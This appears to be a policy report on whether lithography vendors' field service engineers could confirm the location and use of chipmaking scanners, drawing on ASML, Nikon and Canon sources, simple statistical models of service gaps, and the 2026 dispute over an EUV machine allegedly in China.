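# Vendor field service engineers as monitors of lithography machines in chip fabs

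## Scanners, the people who service them, and the two questions a monitor asks

Field service engineers install, maintain and repair chipmaking equipment in customers' chip factories, called fabs. They work for the company that makes the equipment, called the vendor. Some of them service lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Three vendors employ nearly all of those engineers: ASML in the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon in Japan. No country can make advanced AI chips in quantity without scanners, so a government that wants to limit or track those chips has reason to ask where the scanners are and what they are producing. The vendors' engineers already work beside the machines, but whether they could pass on what they learn, and how far anyone should rely on it, depends as much on contracts and law as on engineering.

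### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a scanner prints the pattern for each one. It shines light through a mask, which is a master copy of the pattern, or in the newest machines reflects light off it. The scanner shrinks the image and focuses it onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints again. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, describes the steps before and after exposure. Before it, the fab deposits a film of material on the wafer. Afterwards, the fab bakes and develops the resist, etches the pattern into the film, sometimes bombards the wafer with ions, and strips off the remaining resist. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, and a blank wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips.

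How fine a pattern the scanner can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ is a factor that engineers lower by refining the optics and the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures give finer features, and the types of scanner differ in wavelength and NA.

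Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners are the older generation and still print most of the layers in most chips. The best of them use a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A dry DUV scanner has only air between the lens and the wafer, while an immersion scanner has a thin layer of water there, which raises the numerical aperture and allows the scanner to print finer features. Nikon's product page, *Lineup*, lists a dry machine with an aperture of 0.92 that resolves features of 65 nm, and an immersion machine with the same kind of laser and an aperture of 1.35 that resolves 38 nm.

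Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the scanners use mirrors instead of lenses and have smaller apertures than immersion scanners (0.33 in the standard model). The shorter wavelength more than makes up for this. Wavelength divided by aperture is 143 nm for an immersion scanner and 41 nm for an EUV scanner, so at the same k₁ the EUV scanner prints features about three and a half times finer.

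Fabs can get around part of this gap with multi-patterning. They split one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and expose them one after another, so that the lines of the second fall between the lines of the first. Each exposure stays within what an immersion scanner can resolve, but the finished layer is denser than the scanner could print in a single exposure. This is how a machine with a 38 nm limit can make "7 nm" chips. ("7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, or node, not the measurement of any particular part of the chip.) Multi-patterning takes more time on the scanner and creates more chances to misalign the patterns and ruin the wafer.

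### Why scanners limit the supply of AI chips

AI systems run on advanced processors, which the industry classes as logic chips, and on large amounts of fast memory. According to ASML, manufacturers of the most complex chips need EUV machines. This is true of any company that has to compete on cost, but it is physically possible to make advanced chips without EUV. *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes how SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker whose main customer is Huawei, has done so. The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019, yet SMIC produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 using only immersion scanners and multi-patterning. Without EUV, SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and as few as one chip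 in five may work.

Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter export controls, and their capacity figures are their own estimates, some of them generous. The figures still help show how the number of scanners relates to chip output. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and they estimate that close to 90 went to China by applying China's 70 percent share of sales to the unit count. One such machine could in theory make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7 nm logic chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and with immersion scanners the fab must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times.

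These figures allow a very rough estimate of how few scanners could supply a large AI programme. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, a die being a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. If a wafer holds sixty large dies and only one in five works, Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers. Each wafer takes 116 passes (80 steps, with twelve of them done four times), so the total is about 15 million passes, the theoretical yearly output of six or seven scanners. Real machines stop for repairs, so the true number is probably higher. But the estimate also assumes that immersion scanners print every layer, when simpler machines could print many of them. Even three times as many scanners would be a small part of China's fleet, which the American Enterprise Institute puts at several hundred immersion machines. A monitor who accounts for nine scanners in ten could therefore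 still miss enough to supply a large AI programme.

Besides scanners, Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and the packaging of finished dies into modules as bottlenecks for China. A country short of either could not use all its lithography capacity for AI. Scanners stand out because so few companies can build them.

### The three vendors

ASML makes every type of scanner and is the only company that makes EUV machines. The *Financial performance* section of its 2025 annual report records sales of 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems in 2025, compared with 44 EUV and 374 DUV systems in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of immersion DUV shipments at 90 percent.

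Nikon lists three immersion scanners and some dry machines, but no EUV machines. For a monitor's purposes, its immersion scanners belong in the same class as ASML's, because Nikon (2016) said it had developed an earlier model, the NSR-S631E, for volume production at 7 nm with multiple patterning.

Canon serves the less demanding end of the lithography market. Its product page, *Semiconductor Lithography Equipment*, lists older types of DUV machine and a nanoimprint system, which presses a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. In November 2026 Canon added a dry scanner with a 193 nm laser. Canon lists no immersion or EUV machines.

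| Type | Wavelength | Smallest feature (Nikon's machines) | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | none made by Nikon | ASML |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm, with water | 38 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| Dry DUV, argon fluoride laser | 193 nm | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry DUV, krypton fluoride laser | 248 nm | 110 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry DUV, mercury lamp ("i-line") | 365 nm | 280 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |

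The first two rows matter most for AI chips, because those machines print the critical layers. Export rules cover a similar set of machines. ASML notes that immersion scanners need a licence to leave the European Union, and Nikon states that its lithography systems need authorisation under Japanese law. Monitoring the machines that matter for AI would therefore mean dealing mainly with ASML, less with Nikon, and hardly at all with Canon. It would also leave out scanners that Chinese companies build for themselves, since no foreign vendor services those.

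### Why the machines need engineers

A scanner needs attention long after it is installed. An EUV machine contains over 100,000 parts. Even on a DUV machine, successive layers have to line up to within a few nanometres, and Nikon rates its fastest immersion scanner at 280 wafers an hour with 96 exposures per wafer, or more than seven exposures a second. At that speed, small faults quickly spoil a lot of silicon. An idle machine also costs the customer thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support* page.

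ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff, including service engineers, for the thousands of its systems in fabs around the world. Its recruitment notice *Field Service Engineer*, for a post in Phoenix, Arizona, describes a job installing, testing, repairing and maintaining DUV scanners on the customer's premises. The engineer works twelve-hour shifts that rotate between day and night, and spends more than half the time inside the clean room, the dust-free hall where the machines run. This is one job at an American site, and the arrangement may differ in some Chinese fabs. For China, the American Enterprise Institute says only in general terms that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML itself often provides it on site. Nikon and Canon publish less about how they organise their service.

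Service and upgrades to installed machines brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. The vendor therefore has a commercial reason both to keep visiting and to avoid upsetting the customers who let its engineers in.

A scanner needs service for as long as it is in use. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use. The scanners that a vendor has delivered and that customers still hold are called its installed base. The size of the installed base matters more to a monitor than this year's sales, because a ban on new exports does not remove the scanners already delivered.

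### Location and use

An agreement to limit the production of AI chips fails if one party runs scanners at an undeclared site, and an export control fails similarly if a machine licensed for one fab ends up in another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reason that some governments will see an advantage in cheating, so the others will want ways to detect it, not just assurances. They propose tracking AI chips through their supply chain, which is narrow enough to watch, and mention monitoring fabs as one place to start.

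*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also gives a reason to concentrate on hardware, which is a physical asset and easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. Both works are mainly about chips and the data centres that hold them. Scanners come a step earlier in the supply chain, and they are far fewer and much harder to hide than chips.

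A monitor would want location confirmation and use confirmation from anyone with access to a scanner. Location confirmation is evidence that a particular scanner was at a particular site on a particular date. Use confirmation is evidence of what kind of chips the scanner is making and how many.

A monitor can know where a scanner is without knowing what it is making. Suppose ASML has delivered an immersion scanner to a SMIC fab under a valid licence. ASML knows the address, and its engineers have worked on the machine there. The scanner may print simple 28 nm chips on Monday, with one exposure per layer, and the critical layers of a 7 nm AI processor on Tuesday, with different masks and settings and several exposures per layer. The American Enterprise Institute cites an actual case of this kind, an immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm production.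 That machine appears to be Chinese-made, and so out of reach of any vendor's engineers, but owners of imported scanners can make the same switch.

Whether a monitor needs to know where a scanner is or what it is used for depends on the rule. If an agreement allows immersion scanners only at listed sites, the monitor mostly needs to know location, and seeing a scanner's serial number in the right building largely establishes that. If the rule lets a fab keep its scanners as long as it makes only older kinds of chip, location only tells the monitor where to inspect. Existing export controls involve both questions, since a licence can depend on who receives a machine and on what the buyer says it is for.

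## What engineers do in a fab and what they can see

A vendor's engineers spend the most time with a scanner in the months after delivery, and in later years they may rarely see it. The information they could give a monitor depends on the scanner's stage of life and on whether they work at the fab permanently or only visit. Nearly all the public detail comes from ASML, much of it from job ads and company publicity about sites in the United States and Belgium. Practice in Chinese fabs may differ.

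ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance*, an undated recruitment page, describes two kinds of engineer. Some work at one customer's fab, and others travel to deal with breakdowns, installations and relocations. ASML's undated job notices fit this pattern. ASML expects an engineer who services DUV scanners for Samsung in Austin, Texas, to travel 10 to 20 percent of the time, and one in an EUV post in the same city to travel 50 percent. Resident engineers get to know the building, the neighbouring machines and the customer's staff, while travelling engineers see less of any one fab but can compare several.

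### Delivery, installation and acceptance tests

The best-documented installation involved an unusual machine, the first commercial high-NA EUV scanner, which Intel finished assembling in 2024 at its research site in Hillsboro, Oregon. High-NA scanners are a newer kind of EUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. According to Intel (2024), the scanner travelled in more than 250 crates inside 43 freight containers, by cargo plane to Seattle and then on 20 trucks to Oregon. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* put the installation at about six months' work for 250 ASML and Intel engineers, with calibration still to follow. *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool*, also from Tom's Hardware, includes calibration in the six months.

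Installing an immersion scanner should take fewer people and less time, since ASML installs many of them every year, but the work is similar. ASML expects its DUV engineers in Austin to unload the components, inspect them for damage, assemble and align them, and test the machine. Because they unpack the machine on site, they know which one it is and where it is. They can also see how many other scanners are in the same hall and how much space the fab has left for more. They learn nothing about the scanner's products, because production on it has not started.

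Before a fab puts a scanner into production, the vendor tests it against its specification. ASML tests EUV machines at its own factory and again at the customer's site. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, shows factory overlay results for one EUV model, with a separate bar for each machine. Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lands on another, and the limit for that model was 1.1 nm. ASML therefore has test results for individual machines, and a result from the customer's site would link a particular scanner to a particular fab on a particular date, which is most of what location confirmation requires.

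The same result would reveal little about what the fab will print with the scanner, because an overlay test measures what the machine can do. For a later EUV model, Maas and colleagues note that the test compares the machine's printing with reference wafers that ASML has already etched with a known pattern.

### Scheduled maintenance and breakdowns

Once a scanner is in production, the engineer has to ask the customer for time on it, because the fab loses output whenever the machine stops. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a working day of Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. He starts at seven in the morning with the pass-down report, which covers the customer's problems from the previous twelve hours and what the night team did about them. An hour later he is preparing to brief the customer. While colleagues work at the machine, he studies its data remotely,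 and he asks for more machine time only when he can justify it. He also plans scheduled maintenance, using dashboards that track the condition of the equipment.

This routine produces a lot of paperwork. ASML lists pass-downs, work orders, field service reports, system problem reports and monthly reports among the duties of the Austin post. The notice doesn't describe their contents, but a work order very probably records a serial number, a site and a date, because ASML has to identify the machine to charge for the job and send the right part.

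Spare parts create a second set of records. At a post in Leuven, Belgium, ASML engineers receive the modules they need for maintenance, pack the ones they have replaced, and follow up on those returned for failure analysis. ASML prefers applicants for the post who know logistics software. Each replacement can therefore leave one record of the part installed and another of the part removed. The returned part is also physical evidence, since its wear may show whether the scanner has been running.

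Delivery records alone are weaker evidence. ASML keeps spare parts near its customers' machines and says it fulfils more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours. If a fab installs a delivered part without the vendor's help, the vendor knows where the part went but not which scanner received it.

According to ASML, the local team at Alameda's site handles about 95 percent of problems itself and passes the rest to a regional support network, whose specialists can often work remotely. A monitor who wanted first-hand evidence about a scanner would therefore depend mainly on the few people who work at that fab, and much less on experts at headquarters.

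A repair can reveal more about how a machine is used than an installation does. Alameda specialises in the parts of the scanner that position the wafer and the mask. If layers are misaligned, an engineer with this speciality needs to know how those parts moved and where on the wafer the errors fell, and that data may come from the customer's own production. But the engineer does not necessarily need to know which product is on the wafer to find out why the machine is out of specification. Nor can anyone identify the product by eye, because the finest lines from an immersion scanner are about a tenth as wide as the shortest wavelength of visible light.

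### Remote data and wafer counts

ASML learns some things about its machines without anyone inspecting them. It says its scanners produce real-time data from over 100,000 sensors and actuators (the devices that move or adjust parts), and it uses AI to predict failures. It also offers software for finding lost productivity in a customer's fab.

For EUV at least, ASML also has production totals for individual machines, so it can learn how busy a scanner is without asking an engineer to estimate it. Maas and colleagues reported that one EUV scanner exposed more than half a million wafers in 2020, 15 did in 2021 and 51 did in 2022. They also reported that a single machine exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day in February 2022. Such totals help a monitor judge how many chips a scanner is making, but not what kind.

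These examples come from customers who were willing to share data. They do not show that Chinese fabs let service data leave the building, or that every DUV model reports in the same detail. A customer that wanted to hide its output could refuse a remote connection and let engineers read the data only at the machine.

### Upgrades, moves and retirement

Vendors also sell upgrades for scanners they have already delivered. In 2025 ASML finished upgrading some customers' machines of one EUV model to full specification, including a speed of 220 wafers an hour. It also sells packages that turn older systems into improved models. Upgrades give engineers another reason to visit. Because an upgraded machine may print faster or align layers more accurately, a monitor's list of scanners goes out of date if it records only the model originally delivered.

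Relocation matters most to a monitor worried about undeclared sites. ASML offers a service in which it plans the move, sends qualified installation engineers and rents out the necessary tools, and it can refurbish the machine during the same project. A customer who buys this service gives ASML the old and new addresses, but the service is optional. An owner with experienced staff could try to move a scanner without the vendor, at the risk of damaging it or failing to restore its accuracy. The owner might still need the vendor's help afterwards, and an honest owner would then have to give the new address.

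According to ASML, many customers sell scanners they no longer need, and refurbished machines go to new owners in new markets. ASML helps refurbish and support older machines, but an owner can sell a scanner without asking ASML to refurbish it. This second-hand trade keeps very old equipment running. Nearly all the machines in ASML's PAS 5500 family, introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use, and the company plans to keep them working until at least 2035.

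Retirement leaves the least evidence. If an owner scraps a scanner, stores it or strips it for parts, no vendor engineer needs to be there, and the vendor may notice only that the service calls have stopped. The calls would also stop if the owner had secretly moved the machine and was maintaining it without the vendor.

### How much attention a scanner gets

ASML says it has over 10,000 customer support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines, or about two per machine. Its US recruitment page gives lower, presumably older figures of more than 6,000 engineers for more than 4,000 machines, or about one and a half per machine. Neither page is dated.

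Two engineers per machine means about half a person on duty per machine at any given time. On the Austin roster, an engineer works three or four twelve-hour shifts a week, or about 42 of its 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes four people. The true number on duty is probably lower, because the total seems to include applications specialists, who help customers get better results from their equipment, and the department has more than 1,000 employees at headquarters. Still, at this average, a fab with twenty scanners might have several ASML employees in the building day and night.

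Revenue gives a rougher idea of how service has grown. ASML (2026) reports service and upgrades together, as "Installed Base Management" sales.

- For 2023, Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* (2024) gives a figure of €5.62 billion.
- The €8.2 billion for 2025 comes to roughly €1.6 million per machine, if ASML had about 5,000 machines in the field.
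- For the first nine months of 2026, Europa Press' *ASML gana un 57% más hasta septiembre* (2026) reports €8.5 billion, 41 percent more than in the same period of 2025.

Revenue can grow without an equal growth in visits. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), strong demand for productivity upgrades pushed this revenue about €400 million above ASML's forecast in the third quarter of 2026. ASML attributes the rise in 2025 to a larger installed base, more EUV upgrades and heavier use of the machines by certain customers. The last factor suggests that busy scanners need more work or that some contracts charge by use. Either way, the vendor would have a commercial record of how hard some customers run their machines.

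Estimates for China are less certain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article from a Dutch technology news site, reports that the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue there is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. If the revenue is annual, that implies $3 million to $5 million per machine. This is well above the worldwide average, even though the worldwide fleet includes EUV machines, which need more service, probably because the count of 300 leaves out many of China's older scanners. The revenue estimate therefore cannot show how often engineers visit any one machine.

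### Why EUV and DUV differ

EUV machines need much more attention than DUV machines. Their light source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial version, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. ASML says newer, more complex systems such as EUV still rely heavily on human expertise, even as automatic diagnosis improves.

Uptime figures suggest how much servicing the machines need. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reported that ASML's high-NA scanners were available 84 percent of the time in July 2026. The company was aiming for 90 percent in the fourth quarter and eventually 93 percent. At 84 percent, a machine is out of action for about 27 hours a week, and even at 93 percent it would be out for nearly 12. Engineers don't work through all of those hours,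 since some may be spent waiting for parts or for the machine to settle. But an owner could hardly run such a scanner for long without the vendor noticing. Only ten of these machines were running, at four customers, and older EUV models are more mature.

The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of the maintenance interval implies that planned work alone would give a monitor about two dated sightings of an immersion DUV scanner a year. Breakdowns and upgrades would add more at irregular intervals. A resident team might walk past the scanner every day but would produce a service record only when it worked on the machine. Dry DUV machines and the oldest models may go longer between visits, especially where the customer's technicians know them well.

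So vendor engineers work most closely with EUV machines, which China does not have, and less closely with the immersion machines it relies on. Frequent EUV service would be more useful for monitoring under an international agreement that also covered fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### Work that customers do themselves

Customers' technicians do part of the maintenance, with ASML's help. The Austin engineer's job includes training customers to use the equipment and do routine maintenance, and helping users with ordinary malfunctions. ASML also runs training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain the machines at their own sites. Its customer portal provides up-to-date documentation and some of ASML's software tools.

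This makes the vendor's visits harder to interpret. One fab may call ASML for a fault that another fab's own staff fix overnight, even if both scanners are equally busy. A large chipmaker with years of experience will probably need fewer visits for simple work than a new one.

How long a fab could manage without the vendor's help is uncertain. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) claims that yields in Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but names no source. If this is roughly right, an owner could run an immersion scanner for a year or more without the vendor, though with more and more spoiled wafers. The earlier IO+ article reports that critics think Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy their scanners, so that a freeze on maintenance might not stop their progress at all. An owner who cared more about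 secrecy than cost might accept low yields anyway.

Independent firms could also service the machines, most plausibly older DUV ones, because owners can take parts from second-hand scanners and hire engineers who have left the vendor. ASML lists the loss of knowledge as experienced engineers retire among the difficulties of supporting the PAS 5500. Recent immersion scanners would be harder for an outside firm to service because it would need specialised parts, software and calibration tools. The vendor gets no field service report when someone else does the work.

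The figures for staff, revenue and uptime are all ASML's and should not be applied to Nikon or Canon. Nikon's immersion scanners also need installation, alignment and repair to within nanometres, so the steps are probably much the same. But Nikon ships far fewer of them than ASML, and a fab with one or two Nikon machines is less likely to have a Nikon team permanently on site. Canon's machines are simpler, and their owners may find them easier to maintain without the vendor.

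### How fabs limit what visitors see

Chipmakers have good reason to be careful with vendors' engineers. ASML serves Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which compete with one another, and an engineer who learned how one of them solved a production problem could help the others. Alameda describes using the data he needs to make his case to a customer while "respecting the sensitive nature of their information".

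Escorts, bans on phones and cameras, and confidentiality agreements are common ways to protect such secrets. In its notice for Austin, ASML does not specify which of them apply, and tells applicants only that they must know the customer's rules on behaviour and safety at the site. How strict the rules are probably depends on the visitor. A fab can easily escort someone on a three-day visit to repair one machine. But escorting a resident engineer through every twelve-hour shift would be expensive, so the fab is more likely to rely on badges, locked areas and a signed agreement.

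Engineers in the clean room wear a full suit and gloves and work alongside the fab's staff, which limits what they can do unnoticed. They can count the scanners in their part of the hall and recognise the models, and they may notice that a machine has arrived, left or stopped. They may not see other halls in the same fab. Fabs usually keep masks in closed containers and identify batches of wafers by code. An engineer who wrote down those codes, or asked which of the fab's customers they belonged to, would be going beyond the job, and others might notice.

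Applications specialists may learn more about production than the engineers who repair the machines. ASML says they gather information with customers and use it to optimise the equipment for the customer's production requirements. To do that for a critical layer, they may need to know how fine its pattern is and how accurately it has to line up with the layers below. A monitor interested in how a scanner is being used would therefore want to know what the applications team had worked on, as well as who had serviced the machine. The customer would also have the most reason to protect what the applications team learns.

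The vendor's access thus varies from step to step, and so does what each step could show:

| Step | Vendor's staff | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and installation | A team on site; about six months with Intel's engineers for the first high-NA EUV machine, probably less for DUV | Which machine went into which building, with freight records to compare | Only the type of machine and its surroundings |
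| Acceptance tests | Installation engineers, with the customer | A particular machine at a particular site on a known date | What the machine can do, not what it will make |
| Scheduled maintenance | Engineers at the machine; about every six months for immersion DUV, far more often for EUV | The machine's presence on that date | Wear and perhaps wafer counts |
| Breakdown repair | Usually the local team, with specialists helping remotely | The machine's presence on a date that nobody planned | Possibly error data from production |
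| Remote monitoring | Nobody on site | That a machine is running; its place only if the connection reveals it | Output and condition, if the customer shares the data |
| Upgrade | Engineers at the machine | The machine's presence and its new configuration | A change in what the machine could make |
| Relocation | Installation engineers, if the customer buys the service | The old and new addresses | Very little |
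| Resale or retirement | Possibly nobody | Perhaps only that service calls have stopped | Nothing |
| Maintenance by the customer or an independent firm | Nobody | At most, where the vendor delivered parts | Nothing directly |

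## Confirming where a scanner is

A vendor's engineer who repairs a scanner knows which building it is in. A monitor can use that knowledge only if the engineer checks the machine against a list and the vendor reports the result. This procedure is hypothetical, but it would need little more than the service records ASML's engineers already keep.

### From a visit to a record

The monitor starts with a list that gives each scanner's serial number, model and declared site. The owner declares the sites, and the monitor can check these declarations against the vendor's delivery records. If a vendor has delivered eleven scanners to a company that declares ten, the monitor can ask about the discrepancy before any engineer visits. The declared site should be a specific building, not just a campus, because a chipmaker may run several fabs side by side and an agreement may treat them differently.

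At the fab, the engineer reads the serial number on the machine, compares it with the list and notes the date. Copying the number from the work order would not be enough, because that number may have come from the customer.

An owner could try to cheat by putting one scanner's serial plate on another. An engineer who knew the machine would probably notice, since large modules usually have their own serial numbers and each scanner has its own repair history. But modules also move between machines for ordinary reasons. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, SMIC has reportedly upgraded older ASML DUV scanners with refurbished modules from the second-hand market. The vendor and the monitor would therefore have to agree on which part identifies a scanner. The main frame is a sensible choice, as it is probably the hardest part to replace.

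The vendor then sends the monitor the serial number, the site, the date and a work order reference, which the monitor can use to request the original if someone disputes the record. Confirming the location requires no information about the customer's products.

The last step is to investigate long gaps in a scanner's records. The monitor first asks the vendor whether an engineer visited without filing a record. Then it asks the owner, who may answer that the scanner is idle, that the fab's own technicians maintain it, or that it has been sold. An engineer can check the first two answers by visiting, if the owner agrees. If the owner refuses, the gap stays unresolved, because a vendor has no general right to enter a customer's building.

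Scanners also move for legitimate reasons. Unless owners and vendors report these moves, the list will go out of date and each moved scanner will appear to be missing. ASML (2026) reported selling 17 used lithography systems in the first half of the year. In *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*, a post on an industry forum, Chen reported that Intel had moved an EUV scanner from its Oregon site to a fab in Ireland. Intel confirmed only that it regularly ships older tools between its fabs.

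The procedure is much better at confirming that a scanner is present than at discovering that it has gone. Customers usually request service, so engineers go where the customer sends them. If an owner secretly moves a scanner, the vendor stops receiving calls about it, and no engineer visits the old address to find it missing. A resident team is an exception, since its members may notice the empty space the next morning.

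A single sighting is still evidence of where a scanner was for more than one day, because moving an immersion scanner and restoring its accuracy probably takes weeks at least. If engineers see a scanner in the same hall on 1 March and 20 March, it almost certainly did no production work elsewhere in between, but it could have if the sightings were eight months apart.

### Illustration 1: the age of the last sighting

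Suppose that engineers visit a scanner at random times, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Suppose also that a fixed share of those visits produces a record that reaches the monitor. On an average day, the age of the monitor's latest record is then

mean age = 1 / (rate × share of visits recorded)

With two visits a month and 90 percent of visits recorded, the mean age is 1 / (2 × 0.9) months, or about 17 days. With one visit every four months and 50 percent of visits recorded, it is 1 / (0.25 × 0.5) months, or eight months.

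When visits are random, the latest one is on average a full average gap old, twice as old as it would be if visits were evenly spaced. This is because some gaps are much longer than others, and a day picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Some records will be much older than the average. In the second case, the latest record is more than a year old on 22 percent of days.

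The visit rate and the share of visits recorded count equally in the formula. A monitor who gets a record of every visit instead of half of them cuts the mean age from eight months to four without any extra visits to the fab.

### Illustration 2: how long a silence has to last

A silent scanner is one for which the vendor has received no service call for longer than normal operation would explain. To decide how long that is, the monitor can ask how often a normally working scanner would go that long without a call. Under the same assumptions, with t for the length of the silence,

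chance of no call = e^(−rate × t)

At one call a month, the chance of three months without a call is e^(−3), or 5 percent. At one call every four months, the chance is 47 percent, so a three-month silence means very little.

| Average rate of calls | Silence that a normal scanner has a 5% chance of reaching |
|---|---|
| One a week | 3 weeks |
| Two a month | 6 to 7 weeks |
| One a month | 3 months |
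| One every four months | 12 months |
| One every six months | 18 months |

The 5 percent is the chance that a normal scanner goes silent for that long. The chance that a silent scanner has moved also depends on how often owners move scanners in secret, so it is not necessarily 95 percent. Among hundreds of machines, some will be silent for innocent reasons.

As the bottom rows show, this method could be slow for immersion scanners, which need planned maintenance only about every six months. If IO+ is right that a Chinese fab could keep running for 12 to 18 months before its yields fell, a hidden scanner might do most of its useful work before the silence looked suspicious.

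### Why real visits are different

Planned maintenance follows a calendar, so the monitor knows when to expect a visit. If a visit due in March did not happen, the monitor can ask about it in April instead of waiting 18 months for the lack of contact to become improbable.

Breakdowns tend to come in clusters. When a first repair fails, engineers may return several times in a week and then not again for months. Ten visits in one fortnight raise the average visit rate as much as ten spread over a year, but they confirm the scanner's location only for that fortnight.

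The rate also changes over time. A fab with few orders runs its scanners less and has fewer breakdowns, and technicians call the vendor less often as they gain experience. Missing records also cluster. If one fab forbids engineers to pass on records, the monitor gets none for any scanner there, but a reader who saw only an average of 50 percent recorded could assume that the monitor has some information about every scanner.

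The most serious problem is that the owner decides when to call an engineer. The formulas assume that gaps in contact occur by chance, but an owner who wants to hide a scanner can move it the day after a maintenance visit and have almost the whole interval before the next visit could reveal the move. The owner might also order spare parts for the missing machine to make it look active. A monitor should therefore count only visits in which an engineer saw the scanner, not orders or deliveries.

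These difficulties matter much less for a working EUV machine, because it needs so much service. ASML cited this need for service in 2026, when the US government asked whether one of its EUV machines had reached China.

### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned an EUV machine might have reached China, where ASML has never had permission to send one. He raised this in April, at a meeting that also covered ASML's investments in the United States. Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* made the dispute public in June, relying on unnamed people familiar with the talks.

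After the April meeting, ASML began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", which Bloomberg's reporters reviewed. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It claimed that it could automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connectivity in its EUV machines. It also claimed that customers could not remove or relocate a machine without ASML, because the machines need "specialized handling procedures".

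Several senior US officials, also unnamed, made a different accusation, telling Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines and other components that could be used in EUV systems. They refused to show the evidence, calling it too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine in China. The Commerce Department did not respond when Bloomberg asked whether it had evidence of one.

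ASML denied the allegations, saying it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Given that wording, both sides could be partly right. A part that fits both EUV and DUV machines could be used in an EUV system even if ASML didn't design it specially for one, and a transport frame is not used in the machine at all. Without a list of the alleged shipments, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides disagree about what ASML sent or about how to classify it.

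ASML also argued that a 180-tonne machine in need of constant servicing could hardly be moved, let alone operated, without the company knowing, Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. He adds that US officials had voiced similar suspicions before and produced no evidence. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that some people in the industry ridiculed the idea.

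The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, published in July, found opinion more divided. People briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had been shipped, but some believed related components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected the real complaint was about ASML's DUV exports, most of which are legal.

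The dispute has produced no public finding for either side. Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned* reported that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, said any investigation would be up to the customs service and the government had not started one. In early July he told The Economist that this was still the case. At the end of that month, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) noted that nobody had yet published supporting evidence. By November the US and Dutch governments were arguing instead about the MATCH Act, a US bill that would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools in China. IO+ was then still reporting as fact that ASML had not shipped EUV machines to China.

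### What ASML's case rested on

ASML's case combined evidence from its engineers with evidence from remote monitoring. The remote data better shows when something changes. If a scanner drops off the network at two in the morning, ASML can know at once, whereas an engineer might not arrive until the next shift. ASML's remote connection to its machines seems close. Taipei Times (2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML can remotely force an EUV machine to shut down.

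A lost connection does not show where a machine has gone, or even that it has moved, since the cause may be a power cut, a network fault or routine maintenance. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, presents ASML as saying it can track every EUV system in real time, but the quoted parts of the document concern only detecting interruptions. After an interruption, someone has to look at the machine to confirm where it is, and that person will usually be a resident ASML engineer.

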